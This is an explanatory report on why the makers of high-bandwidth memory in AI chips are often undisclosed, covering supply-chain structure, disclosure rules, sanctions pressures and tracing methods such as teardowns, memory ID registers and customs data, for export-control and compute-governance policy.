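# Supply-chain opacity in AI hardware and what it means for export controls and compute governance

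## What is inside an AI chip, and who makes each part?

Supply-chain opacity in AI hardware means that a government, an outside researcher or a company inside the supply chain cannot tell who made a part of an AI chip, how many such parts exist or where they went. An AI chip is a finished package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which supply the dies with data quickly. Several companies contribute to each package, and the buyer may never learn which of them made the memory. The clearest case is Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which ships HBM without a named source, as Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026).

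Gaps of this kind matter most for two kinds of policy. One is export controls, which are legal rules that require a seller to get a government's permission, usually a license, before supplying certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on the US rules, explains that BIS also claims jurisdiction over some items that foreign companies make with US software or technology. The US has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it.

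Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to govern AI development. For example, a government might require companies to report large clusters of chips, or two governments might agree to cap computing power and count each other's hardware. Chips suit such plans because they are physical objects that few factories can make, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can make more. But the plans require someone who can find and count the chips.

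### From design to wafer

An AI chip starts with a chip designer, a company that designs logic dies and has others manufacture them. The research group Epoch AI tracks the four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The designer sends the circuit layout to a foundry, a factory that makes logic dies to other companies' designs. All four use TSMC, in Taiwan, which builds the circuit layer by layer on round silicon wafers, each holding many copies of the die.

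The foundry therefore has the full layout and knows how many dies it has made. It knows much less about what happens to them next. It knows which company placed the order, but that company's customers are several steps away, and the foundry does not need information about them to make the dies.

Outsiders can see even less. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. The same production lines also make chips for smartphones, PCs and networking equipment, so a researcher who knew TSMC's total output would still know little about how many AI chips it made. HBM goes almost exclusively into AI hardware, so its volume is a much better guide to AI chip production.

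### How a memory stack works

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. In a PC, the DRAM sits on separate chips some distance from the processor, and data travels between them through fairly narrow channels on the circuit board. HBM makers instead stack the DRAM dies, and the stack sits right beside the logic die.

SK Hynix, the South Korean memory company, describes the process in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for a share offering in the United States. The company first makes DRAM dies on wafers and inspects them, repairing some of the failures with a laser and scrapping the rest. The dies in a stack communicate through through-silicon vias, which are microscopic holes in the silicon with vertical electrodes that link each layer to the next. SK Hynix's main current products have eight or twelve DRAM dies. Between the layers, the company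 injects a liquid that hardens, protects the circuits and lets heat escape better than the films used in other methods.

A base die at the bottom of the stack passes data between the DRAM above it and the adjacent processor. Memory makers are now developing "custom" HBM, in which the base die also takes over some functions of the customer's own processor. A maker of custom HBM therefore has to work on part of the chip's design, whereas a supplier of standard memory needs to know little about the chip its product will go into.

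Small error rates compound quickly in an HBM stack. Suppose each of twelve layers has a 98 percent chance of joining without a fault, and a single fault ruins the whole stack. Then about 78 percent of stacks will work (0.98^12). At 95 percent per layer, only 54 percent will. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a company can be good at making ordinary DRAM and still struggle with HBM.

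AI work needs this memory because processor speeds have grown much faster than memory speeds. AI Frontiers traces the term for this problem, the "memory wall", to William Wulf and Sally McKee, who coined it in 1994. To produce each new piece of text, for example, a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, each reading takes a fiftieth of a second, so the chip can read them at most fifty times a second, however fast its logic dies are. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users with each reading, though each user's text also takes up memory.

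Because an HBM stack sits so close to the processor, the two can exchange data over many more parallel connections than ordinary DRAM allows, and with less power. AMD released the first product to use HBM, a graphics chip for gamers, in 2015. Nvidia announced a data-center chip with HBM the following year. According to AI Frontiers, every major maker of AI chips now uses it, including Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip carries eight stacks.

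### What the memory costs

Analysts often put HBM at about half the production cost of an AI chip. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* gives a typical breakdown for Nvidia's H100 at the end of 2024: 50 percent for HBM, 40 percent for the logic die and packaging combined, and 10 percent for everything else, such as circuit boards. The HBM figure is now too low for the large US designers. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on chip components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon grew by eleven percentage points in under two years.

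| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts, such as substrate and power delivery | 15% | 10% |

The estimates come from financial disclosures, supplier filings and analysts' reports, so they carry a fair amount of error. If only memory prices were at either end of their plausible range, HBM's share in late 2025 would be between 60 and 67 percent. If every other component were also at the opposite extreme, the range would widen to between 54 and 73 percent.

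The share rose because designers put more memory into each chip and HBM became more expensive. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, against 141 in the H200. Average HBM prices grew at double-digit annual rates through 2024 and 2025, according to figures from the market researcher Gartner cited in SK Hynix's prospectus. The cost figures here cover only making the chip, not the servers, networking and buildings around it, and they don't show the price that the designer charges. They also don't apply to Huawei, which Epoch AI does not track.

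### The companies that make HBM

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) estimates that SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent.

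Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue was $8.7 billion in the third quarter and SK Hynix's was $7.6 billion, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (권, 2026). Bernstein based this on export statistics from the regions where the two companies have their plants, so it is less precise than figures from the companies' own accounts.

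Part of the swing comes from the way designers buy memory. Each customer puts HBM through a long series of its own tests before accepting it in volume. The market researcher TrendForce, whom 권 also cites, found that problems with data signals had delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's HBM4, the newest generation, and pushed full production into the third quarter. Because of this testing, a designer that buys directly from a memory maker knows exactly whose stacks are in its chips, and the memory maker knows who the designer is. The public doesn't have this information. SK Hynix reports in its prospectus that its two largest customers brought in 14.8 and 12.4 percent of its revenue in early 2026, but it doesn't name them. It also sells some products through distributors, who hold stock for resale, and it probably knows less about the final buyers of those products.

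The Chinese entrant, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is already a serious competitor in ordinary DRAM but is far behind in HBM. Its share of world DRAM revenue was 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year before, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%* (2026). The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company has begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that still brings in most HBM revenue worldwide. In late October 2026, Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT planned to start HBM3E production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. A month later, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. The reports are compatible if the small quantities were trial batches.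 At those yields, CXMT has to make about three times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

### Packaging

The logic dies and memory stacks are joined during packaging. Nearly all leading AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects the package to the circuit board. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the logic die and the memory.

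Even fewer companies do this step than make the memory. Wang put TSMC's share of CoWoS capacity at about 90 percent in late 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats the capacity as essentially TSMC's. This is partly because an interposer is a piece of patterned silicon, and a foundry already has the tools and skills to make one. Designers also have good reason to stay with a packager that makes few mistakes, because a botched package can waste a logic die and several memory stacks, which together make up most of the chip's cost. There is also little spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers take 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS supply, even after TSMC's expansion in 2025.

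Independent packaging firms, called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), do similar work on a smaller scale. Two Chinese OSATs, JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, have processes that resemble CoWoS, but Wang found too little public information to judge how well they could join Chinese memory to Chinese processors.

The company that packages the chip is the last to handle the logic dies and memory stacks separately, so it can count both and see where each came from. Once the package is closed, checking who made a memory stack without relying on anyone's records generally requires taking the chip apart.

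### From package to data center

The finished chip may pass through several more companies. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company sells some of its data-center hardware as single modules and some as whole racks, and its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. A server maker adds ordinary processors, networking, power supply and cooling, then delivers the machines to a cloud company or another operator. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, but their manufacturing partners hold the stock of finished chips, according to Epoch AI.

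Each sale separates the chip's designer further from its user. In *Segment Information*, a part of its accounts, Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of the data-center revenue from its Taiwan-based customers in fiscal year 2026 traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. This shows that the company on the invoice and the company that runs the chips are often on different continents, and that Nvidia has to work out how they are connected, though it does not prove that Nvidia loses track of particular shipments.

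The cloud company at the end of the supply chain knows which building and rack each chip sits in and which customers rent the machines, including many of the companies that develop AI models. It usually knows the capacity, speed and generation of the memory in the chip's package, because these are on the data sheet, but the manufacturer of the memory stacks usually isn't listed there.

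## Why is the maker of the memory often not named?

Usually at least one customer knows which company made a memory stack, but the public, the regulator or the buyer of the finished chip may not. The maker may also not know where its product ended up. Any of these gaps can exist without the others, and a measure that closes one may not help with the others.

### Hidden from whom?

In its annual report, Nvidia names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, but it doesn't disclose how much memory each one supplies or for which products. Outsiders therefore can't tell whose memory is in a particular chip, though Nvidia can.

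A regulator can lack information that companies have. In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked 22 chip suppliers how much they used Chinese foundries. The suppliers knew which factories they were paying, but BIS had to collect the figures itself. According to a BIS press release, it did so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government special powers over industry. BIS received each company's answers but published only totals.

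The buyer of a chip may know less about who made it than the company that sold it. A carmaker can see an American brand on a chip without knowing which foundry made it, and a cloud company may likewise not know who made the memory in its AI chips.

A manufacturer that sells ordinary memory chips through a distributor may not know who buys them, though the buyer can read the manufacturer's name on the chips. SK Hynix writes in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, that it relies much less on distributors than it used to.

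For export controls, the gaps in what the regulator and the maker know matter most, because a license requirement is hard to apply to a sale that neither can see. Publishing suppliers' names would help outside researchers but would not show where a shipment went.

### Information that nobody passes on

The maker's name often gets lost because sellers don't pass it on with the goods, not because anyone decided to keep it secret. The best evidence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* (December 2024), although its survey did not cover HBM. Mature-node chips are made with older manufacturing processes and go into cars, medical devices, household appliances and weapons.

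BIS received data from 97 companies in six industries that put such chips into their products. The companies had combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion, and BIS estimated that their products contained $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales in 2023. BIS mainly asked whether any of the chips came from foundries owned by companies based in China. Some 44 percent of the companies could not tell, 38 percent had products with at least some chips from those foundries, and only 17 percent could confirm that they sold products with none.

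BIS found that product manufacturers seldom deal directly with the Chinese foundries and generally don't receive information about the foundry when they buy chips. Brand names were little help, because US and European designers had sold virtually all of the Chinese-made chips that the companies identified. Taking a product apart often didn't reveal the foundry, since many chips have no visible feature that shows which factory made them. One company said that its suppliers may refuse to share component details they consider proprietary, and that its own databases may lack facts such as the manufacturing process because they are confidential. It also said that for many parts, a distributor rather than the company is the official buyer.

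Defense suppliers had similar trouble, although they have more reason than most to find out. They could name the foundry for only 23 percent of the defense products they knew or expected to contain chips made in China. This will complicate compliance with a US law that, from December 2027, bars federal agencies from buying products with chips from certain Chinese companies.

The number of parts explains some of the ignorance. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips. BIS estimated that Chinese-owned foundries had made about 2.8 percent of all the chips in the companies' products, which would be nearly 50 chips in such a car. To confirm that there are none, a carmaker would have to trace all 1,700. The answer also depends on what counts as a Chinese foundry. By revenue, 66 percent of the products contained or probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. The figure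 rose to 84 percent when BIS also counted the plants that foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung run in China.

The estimates of volume are less reliable than the finding that companies don't know. Three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips, so an error by one of them would noticeably shift the total. The 44 percent figure counts each company equally, so no single company could change it by much.

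That figure can't be applied to HBM, because an AI chip has a handful of memory stacks rather than hundreds of small parts, nearly all the world's HBM comes from three companies, and the chip designer tests what it buys. But server makers, cloud companies and others further along the supply chain are in much the same position as the companies in the survey. They buy a finished product and have to ask where its parts came from unless the seller tells them.

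### Contracts and bargaining

Companies that do know the supplier often have commercial reasons not to name it, the simplest being that they have agreed to keep it confidential. Nvidia lists nondisclosure agreements with employees and other companies among the ways it protects its intellectual property. It doesn't disclose whether these agreements cover its memory orders, but confidentiality clauses in supply contracts commonly cover prices and quantities. A designer bound by such a clause would need its suppliers' consent to publish a breakdown of its memory purchases.

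Keeping the breakdown secret also helps the buyer negotiate. *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) says SK Hynix has reportedly secured more than two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 orders. If Nvidia disclosed that share, SK Hynix could be confident that its rivals were supplying less than a third, and it could hold out for a higher price. Samsung and Micron would learn how badly Nvidia wanted an alternative. A buyer with three possible suppliers does better if each has to guess what the others have offered. Secrecy has limited effect, however, because each supplier knows its own volume and can estimate the designer's total memory purchases from the number of chips the designer sells.

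Memory makers have their own reasons for not disclosing who buys their memory. SK Hynix typically settles quantities and prices with each customer at the time of purchase, so a customer that knew what others were getting could negotiate harder. Demand has also exceeded supply in recent quarters, and the company has had to choose which customers to serve first. A published list of customers and quantities would reveal those choices to every buyer. In its prospectus, SK Hynix warns investors that customers who don't get enough memory may turn to competitors, and that industry groups may complain to politicians about how it divides its output.

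The tests that HBM must pass before a chip designer accepts it are sensitive for both the designer and the memory maker. A failed test could hurt the memory maker's share price and its talks with other customers. Announcing that a new type of memory has passed could reveal when the designer's unreleased chip will be ready. With custom HBM, a detailed account of the memory would also reveal part of the processor's design. If several suppliers pass, the designer can use different makers' stacks in different batches of the same chip, which it could not do if the data sheet named one maker.

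Companies still name each other when publicity suits them. In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) and SK Hynix jointly announced an agreement on the supply and development of advanced memory, including memory for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI supercomputers. SK Hynix described the partnership in its prospectus the next month. But the prospectus doesn't name SK Hynix's largest customers, so the size of the relationship remains secret.

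### What accounting rules require

*International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments*, or IFRS 8, requires listed companies to tell investors if a single customer brings in 10 percent or more of their revenue. The company must report the total amount from that customer and the part of the business that earned it, but it "need not disclose the identity" of the customer. Companies that the seller knows to be under common control count as one customer toward the threshold.

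The international standard was modeled on US accounting rules, which have the same threshold and also let companies leave out the name. The International Accounting Standards Board decided against a general exemption for information that could help competitors, so a company can't omit the amount on those grounds, though leaving out the name still protects the company to some extent.

IFRS 8 has no equivalent rule about suppliers, so a company could buy all its memory from one maker without having to report it under this standard. The standard also applies only to companies whose shares or bonds trade publicly, or that are preparing to issue such securities.

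The latest disclosures by Nvidia and SK Hynix follow the rules closely:

| | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | SK Hynix, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Names three memory makers, without their shares | Describes its main equipment makers by country |
| Customers above 10 percent | Two direct customers, with 22 and 14 percent of revenue, unnamed | Largest customer, with 23.9 percent of revenue, unnamed |
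| Basis for revenue by country | Location of the customer's headquarters | Location of SK Hynix's own sales offices |

The last row matters to anyone trying to track hardware across borders, because neither company reports revenue by where the goods are now. During its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia switched to counting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. SK Hynix attributed 19.7 percent of its 2025 revenue to China because its Chinese sales subsidiaries made those sales.

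Outsiders can sometimes work out a name that a company leaves out. According to Bizhankook (2026), a Korean business news site, SK Hynix's annual business report refers only to a "single external customer". Asia Business Daily identified the customer as Nvidia and estimated that it had spent 23.3 trillion won in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Nvidia is a reasonable guess because few companies could buy so much memory.

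The guess is of limited use, though, because the amount covers everything the customer bought, which may include ordinary DRAM and flash storage, so it can't be converted into a number of HBM stacks. The guess is also hard to extend to later periods. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's largest customer accounted for only 14.8 percent of revenue. If this was still Nvidia, its purchases had risen to about 7.8 trillion won, from a quarterly average of 5.8 trillion in 2025, and its share fell because SK Hynix's total sales grew faster. But the second-largest customer was close behind at 12.4 percent, and the percentages alone can't show which of the two is Nvidia.

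### Laws that protect industrial technology

South Korea, home of the two largest HBM makers, treats much of their know-how as a national asset. *Regulatory Comparison of Advanced, National Core, and Strategic Technologies* (2025), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, describes several overlapping categories of protected technology. The government decides which technologies belong in them, and the Industrial Technology Protection Act guards against leaks. Samsung says on its *Security* page that its semiconductor technologies fall into two of the protected categories, national key technologies and national high-tech strategic technologies.

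Two cases involving former SK Hynix employees show the extent of this protection. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Former Researcher Who Joined US Micron Granted Injunction* describes a senior HBM designer who left in July 2022. Every year since 2015, he had pledged not to work for a competitor for two years after leaving. Around the time he resigned, he signed a confidentiality agreement on national core technologies and a non-compete agreement that named Micron. He went to Micron anyway, and a court granted an injunction against the move.

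The other case is criminal. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that prosecutors in Seoul charged a former employee under the technology protection law. The prosecutors allege that he accepted a job offer in 2022 from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, and unlawfully obtained and used SK Hynix's trade secrets while HiSilicon was recruiting him. The secrets included hybrid bonding, a way of joining layers of silicon that will be important for future HBM.

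Both cases are about how to make memory, not who buys it. The June 2026 announcement shows that a Korean memory maker can name a major customer. The laws probably add to the secrecy indirectly. An engineer who could be prosecuted over a technical document has good reason not to talk to outsiders at all, even about matters the law may not cover, such as which customer a batch was for. These engineers would be among the best sources for a researcher trying to find out who made a part.

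### Fear of sanctions

Export controls give companies a reason to hide who supplies whom. In August 2020, BIS barred companies from supplying Huawei with products made using certain US technology or software unless they had a license. SK Hynix suspended its sales to Huawei and to the Huawei affiliates on the US trade blacklist the following month, according to its prospectus. A company that kept selling such products to Huawei without a license would be breaking US law, and neither company would want to disclose the sales.

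Lawful suppliers also have reason to be cautious. SK Hynix makes DRAM and flash memory in China and needs US-made equipment for its factories there. It had a standing authorization from BIS until the end of 2025, but now has to submit its plans for approval every year, and its current license covers only 2026. Any sign that its memory was reaching a forbidden customer could therefore threaten these factories, even though they don't make HBM.

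Memory makers also face pressure from China. In May 2023, the Chinese internet regulator announced that Micron had failed a security review, and it banned operators of critical information infrastructure from buying the company's products. SK Hynix's sales subsidiaries in the United States brought in 64.7 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and those in China brought in 24.3 percent. SK Hynix therefore has much to lose if either government sees it as the other's supplier.

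Chinese buyers have another reason not to name a supplier, because doing so gives US officials a target. A foreign supplier could lose its access to US technology, and a Chinese one may depend on imported equipment. Users of Chinese chips may also prefer not to draw attention. SK Hynix notes that BIS warned the industry in May 2025 that using chips made by Chinese companies could violate US export controls and lead to enforcement action.

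### Ordinary business or evasion?

Most of the secrecy around memory looks like ordinary business practice rather than a response to export controls. Nvidia doesn't disclose what share of its memory comes from each supplier, even though its purchases from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are legal and well known. Carmakers and medical device companies are just as unsure about the origin of much cheaper chips, most of which they were free to buy from anyone. Accounting rules let sellers leave out their customers' names whether or not export controls apply to the product.

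Some of the secrecy may not be innocent. When a sale is illegal, the parties need to hide the supplier to make the sale possible, even if they have no commercial secrets to protect. This could explain Huawei's silence about its memory supplier, but Huawei could also be shielding a lawful Chinese supplier from new restrictions. That would still be an attempt to defeat or weaken export controls, though no one would have broken the law.

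An unnamed supplier is, by itself, weak evidence of wrongdoing because leaving suppliers unnamed is so common. Suppose that nine out of ten lawful suppliers and all unlawful ones go unnamed. Learning that a supplier is unnamed then raises the odds that it is unlawful by a factor of only about 1.1 (1 divided by 0.9), for example from 1:4 to about 1:3.6. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most lawful suppliers also go unnamed. Investigators could infer more from a missing name in an industry where companies normally published their suppliers, which is one argument for the proposals to make disclosure compulsory.

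A better sign is how a company responds when the regulator asks in private. Nvidia's commercial reasons for secrecy concern its competitors and suppliers, so giving BIS a full breakdown of its memory purchases would do it little harm, provided the agency kept it confidential. A company evading controls would expose itself by doing the same. But the test works only on companies within the regulator's reach, and only if they have the information. In the BIS survey, 44 percent of the companies couldn't say whether they were using Chinese-made chips, and there is no reason to think most of them were hiding anything. A company that did want to hide its supplier could give the same answer, and BIS would need other evidence to tell the difference.

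## How can outsiders find out who made a part?

Outsiders can investigate who made a part by examining it or by checking records of its manufacture and sale. Examining the part is more reliable, but it only works for chips that someone can obtain. Records cover far more chips, but they often leave out names or group HBM with other products.

### Taking a chip apart

In a teardown, a laboratory dismantles a chip to identify its parts and their makers. It first photographs the package and reads the codes on the outside. On ordinary memory, these codes can be enough to identify the maker. Micron's guide to its part marks lists the company's logo, a date code with the year and week, and the revision of the die. Some Micron products also carry a unique number inscribed by laser. An AI chip usually shows only the marks of the company that sells it, because the memory stacks sit inside the package.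 Outside marks are also fairly easy to grind off and replace.

X-rays let the laboratory see inside the package without opening it. Metal blocks X-rays much better than silicon does, so the images show the solder joints and wiring. An analyst can use these to work out how many logic dies and memory stacks the package contains and how they connect. The images rarely reveal the maker, but they show the analyst where to cut into the package.

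Outsiders can look for markings on the dies inside a package, but opening the package usually destroys it. Technicians remove the lid, dissolve the resin around the dies with acid or grind it away, separate the dies, and examine them under a microscope. Chip companies often put a name or logo, a part code and a year into the metal layers of a die, where nobody can easily change them after manufacture. The year usually refers to the design, so a factory may have made the die much later. A memory stack takes more work than a logic die because its DRAM dies are thin and the markings may be on a buried surface.

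To examine a cross-section, technicians cut through the stack, polish the cut surface and view it with an electron microscope. They can count the DRAM layers, measure the memory cells and through-silicon vias, and check the material between the layers. SK Hynix fills those gaps with a liquid that hardens, so a film there would be evidence that another company made the stack.

Analysts also compare the die with dies whose makers they know. A memory die's layout has so many details that two companies are very unlikely to produce the same one independently, so a match across the whole die is close to proof of who made it, even without markings. A logic die's layout mainly reflects the work of the chip designer, who may use more than one foundry. To identify the foundry, analysts also measure the transistors and wiring and compare them with samples of each foundry's manufacturing process.

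Physical evidence can overturn a reasonable inference about who made a chip. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that US rules had stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, and wrote that the later Ascend 910B was made in mainland China. But the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, quoted by TechPowerUp, wrote that the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips used TSMC's process, and that the US government and others had obtained samples. The Canadian teardown firm TechInsights then reported TSMC dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

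### What one sample can't show

A teardown identifies who made the parts in one sample. It doesn't show how many such parts exist, when the maker sold them or how they reached the company that built the chip. Whether a sale was legal often depends on those facts. For example, a memory stack sold before the US restrictions of December 2024 looks the same under a microscope as one of the same design sold afterwards.

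TSMC responded to the 910C teardown by pointing out that the die matched one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024 and was not a more recent or more advanced product, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. It added that production and sales of the chips that reached Huawei had stopped since then. The teardown is consistent with that account, but it would look the same if some of the dies had left TSMC later. A laboratory can tell that a part was made before the sample arrived, and a date code may narrow down when. The part could still have been sold long after it was made if someone held it in stock.

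A few samples are also a poor guide to a whole product line. TechInsights found memory from two makers in the 910C, so a laboratory that opened only one chip might have missed one of them. If a second maker supplied the memory for one chip in five, a random sample of five chips would miss that maker about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Real samples tend to be less informative than random ones because chips from a single purchase often come from the same production batch.

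Anyone with a chip and a well-equipped laboratory can do a teardown, including governments and competing chip companies. Most other outsiders depend on specialist firms, which sell the details to subscribers and publish only the main findings. Readers of a firm's press statement therefore can't check the images and measurements behind it. But the companies it names can object if it is wrong. TSMC, for example, commented on the age of the die but did not deny making it.

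### China's action against TechInsights

On October 9, 2025, six days after the news of the 910C teardown, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list. According to China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the listed companies may not import from China, export to it or make new investments there. People and organizations in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

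The timing suggests a connection with the firm's work on Huawei but doesn't prove one, because the ministry listed 13 other entities that day. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that those entities included some drone companies, and that TechInsights had played a key role since 2023 in uncovering Huawei's technological secrets. Global Trade Alert's database entry, *China*, shows that the measure also covers the firm's nine subsidiaries and gives no end date. Digital Policy Alert's similar entry, *China*, lists the order as in force.

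China's listing of TechInsights makes samples harder to get, but the firm can still analyze them in laboratories outside China. It can no longer lawfully buy a chip from a Chinese seller, and a Chinese data center employee who told it when a server arrived would be breaking the ban. Losing that kind of information may matter more in the long run than losing direct purchases. Analysts can still identify who made the memory in a chip that came through several unnamed intermediaries, but they will know less about where the chip came from and whether it was typical.

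TechInsights has kept working on Huawei's products. On a page titled *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*, it advertised an analysis of a newer Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, in which it identified the manufacturing process as N+3, from the Chinese foundry SMIC. In November 2026 it was still publishing teardowns and industry news. But phone teardowns are weak evidence that TechInsights can still get AI chips. Phones are consumer products that travelers can carry across a border, whereas most Ascend chips go into servers for Chinese companies and government bodies, which have little reason to resell them to a foreign laboratory.

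### Identity data in the memory

A memory stack also stores a record of its own origin. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), from the industry body that sets memory standards, requires each stack to have an 82-bit identification register. Besides technical details such as capacity, the register holds these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A code for Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, with all other values reserved |
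| Manufacturing location | A code that each maker defines for itself |
| Manufacturing date | Year and week |
| Serial number | 34 bits, unique to each device |

Thirty-four bits allow about 17 billion serial numbers, far more than any maker needs. The standard requires only that the numbers be unique, not sequential, so an outsider can't safely estimate production from the gap between two of them. If the maker keeps detailed enough records, it could look up a number and find out which customer first received the stack.

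The logic die beside the stack can read the register through a test port, even while the memory is in normal use. A second port lets the memory maker test the stack without the logic die, although the logic die can switch this port off until the power is next lost. Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021), a manual for networking chips that use HBM, describes the second port as a connection for factory tests. It identifies the memory's makers only as "leading memory industry vendors", though stacks that follow the standard contain the maker's code.

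The owner of a chip therefore depends on the chip designer's software to pass on the memory maker's code. AMD's Linux driver can do this. Messinger, an AMD engineer, added a function that displays the memory maker's name, such as "samsung" or "hynix", and AMD's management software has a field for it. In *drm/amdgpu*, Lazar made the driver read a four-bit vendor code from a register on some of AMD's data center AI chips. The driver skips this step in virtual machines that have only a virtualized share of the chip, so a cloud customer may not be able to see the memory maker even when the machine's owner can.

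AMD's experience also gives reason not to trust such a label too much. Lazar had to stop the driver from using an earlier source of the vendor data because it was unreliable on some of these chips. In April 2025 another *drm/amdgpu* patch proposed that the driver report Samsung for one chip generation without reading anything from the memory. That may have been correct at the time, but the driver would still have reported Samsung if AMD had started using another supplier.

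Other designers reveal less, or at least make the information harder to find. A user reported in *Memory Brand/Type*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, that a Windows program could show the brand of a graphics card's memory but none of the Linux tools he had checked did. The post concerns an old driver, so it is weak evidence about current AI chips. Huawei's *Interface List* for its Ascend 950 generation contains a command named "hbm_product_info". The name suggests that an operator can look up details of the memory, but those details may not include the maker, and Huawei controls the software that reports them.

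Ordinary software can't overwrite the register, but a chip designer can change what the driver displays, so an inspector who suspects deception would have to read the register with trusted equipment or software. Even then, a memory maker that wanted to hide could have stored a false code. The 2015 standard also has no code for CXMT or any other Chinese company. Later standards may have changed the fields, but HBM kept the same type of test port through the HBM3 generation, according to Cadence, which makes chip design software.

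Ordinary computer memory is more open. The memory modules in PCs and servers also store the manufacturer codes that JEDEC assigns, and common software can read them. If an AI chip's designer gave its customers the same access, any data center could check who made its memory stacks without damaging any chips.

### Customs data

Customs records can reveal shipments that neither party has announced, but international statistics don't separate HBM from other memory. Countries classify goods with codes whose first six digits mean the same everywhere. HBM falls under 8542.32, "Memories", as Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)?* shows. The same code covers the DRAM in a laptop and the flash storage in a phone. Customs authorities have had little financial reason to divide it further, since many countries charge no duty on memory, including Korea,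 where the standard rate is zero.

Individual countries can add digits to customs codes, and South Korea has a separate code for memory that combines several dies in a package. Analysts use exports of these multichip packages as an imperfect proxy for HBM exports, since the category also includes products such as phone memory that combines DRAM with flash. But South Korea makes so much HBM that HBM accounts for much of the movement in the figures.

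The location of the factories helps to identify the exporter. Digitimes reported figures from the Korean data company Aicel for Icheon and Cheongju, where SK Hynix has its main plants. Multichip exports from there were worth about $1.29 billion in January 2025, more than double a year earlier but 29.8 percent below December. Adjusted for January's fewer working days, the fall was 19.3 percent. An investor could have seen the drop well before SK Hynix published its quarterly results. The statistics can't show whether the cause was lower HBM sales, a change in prices or weaker demand for other multichip products.

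A part's export destination is another clue. South Korea's memory exports to Taiwan grew by 225.7 percent in the first half of 2024, to $4.26 billion, according to Evertiq's *Korea's memory exports to Taiwan spike 225% driven by strong HBM demand*. Evertiq, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, attributes the increase mainly to HBM that SK Hynix supplied for Nvidia's chips. That makes sense because TSMC packages those chips in Taiwan, but the customs figures alone don't identify the buyer.

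A shipment's destination is often just the next factory. AMRO (2026), a regional economic research body, notes that a significant share of Korean memory goes to China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia for assembly. After packaging, the memory crosses the next border as part of an AI chip or a server, and customs officers record it under the code for that product. Memory that reaches a forbidden buyer inside a finished chip would therefore not appear in that buyer's memory imports. The records also depend on what exporters declare, and smugglers have a strong incentive to lie.

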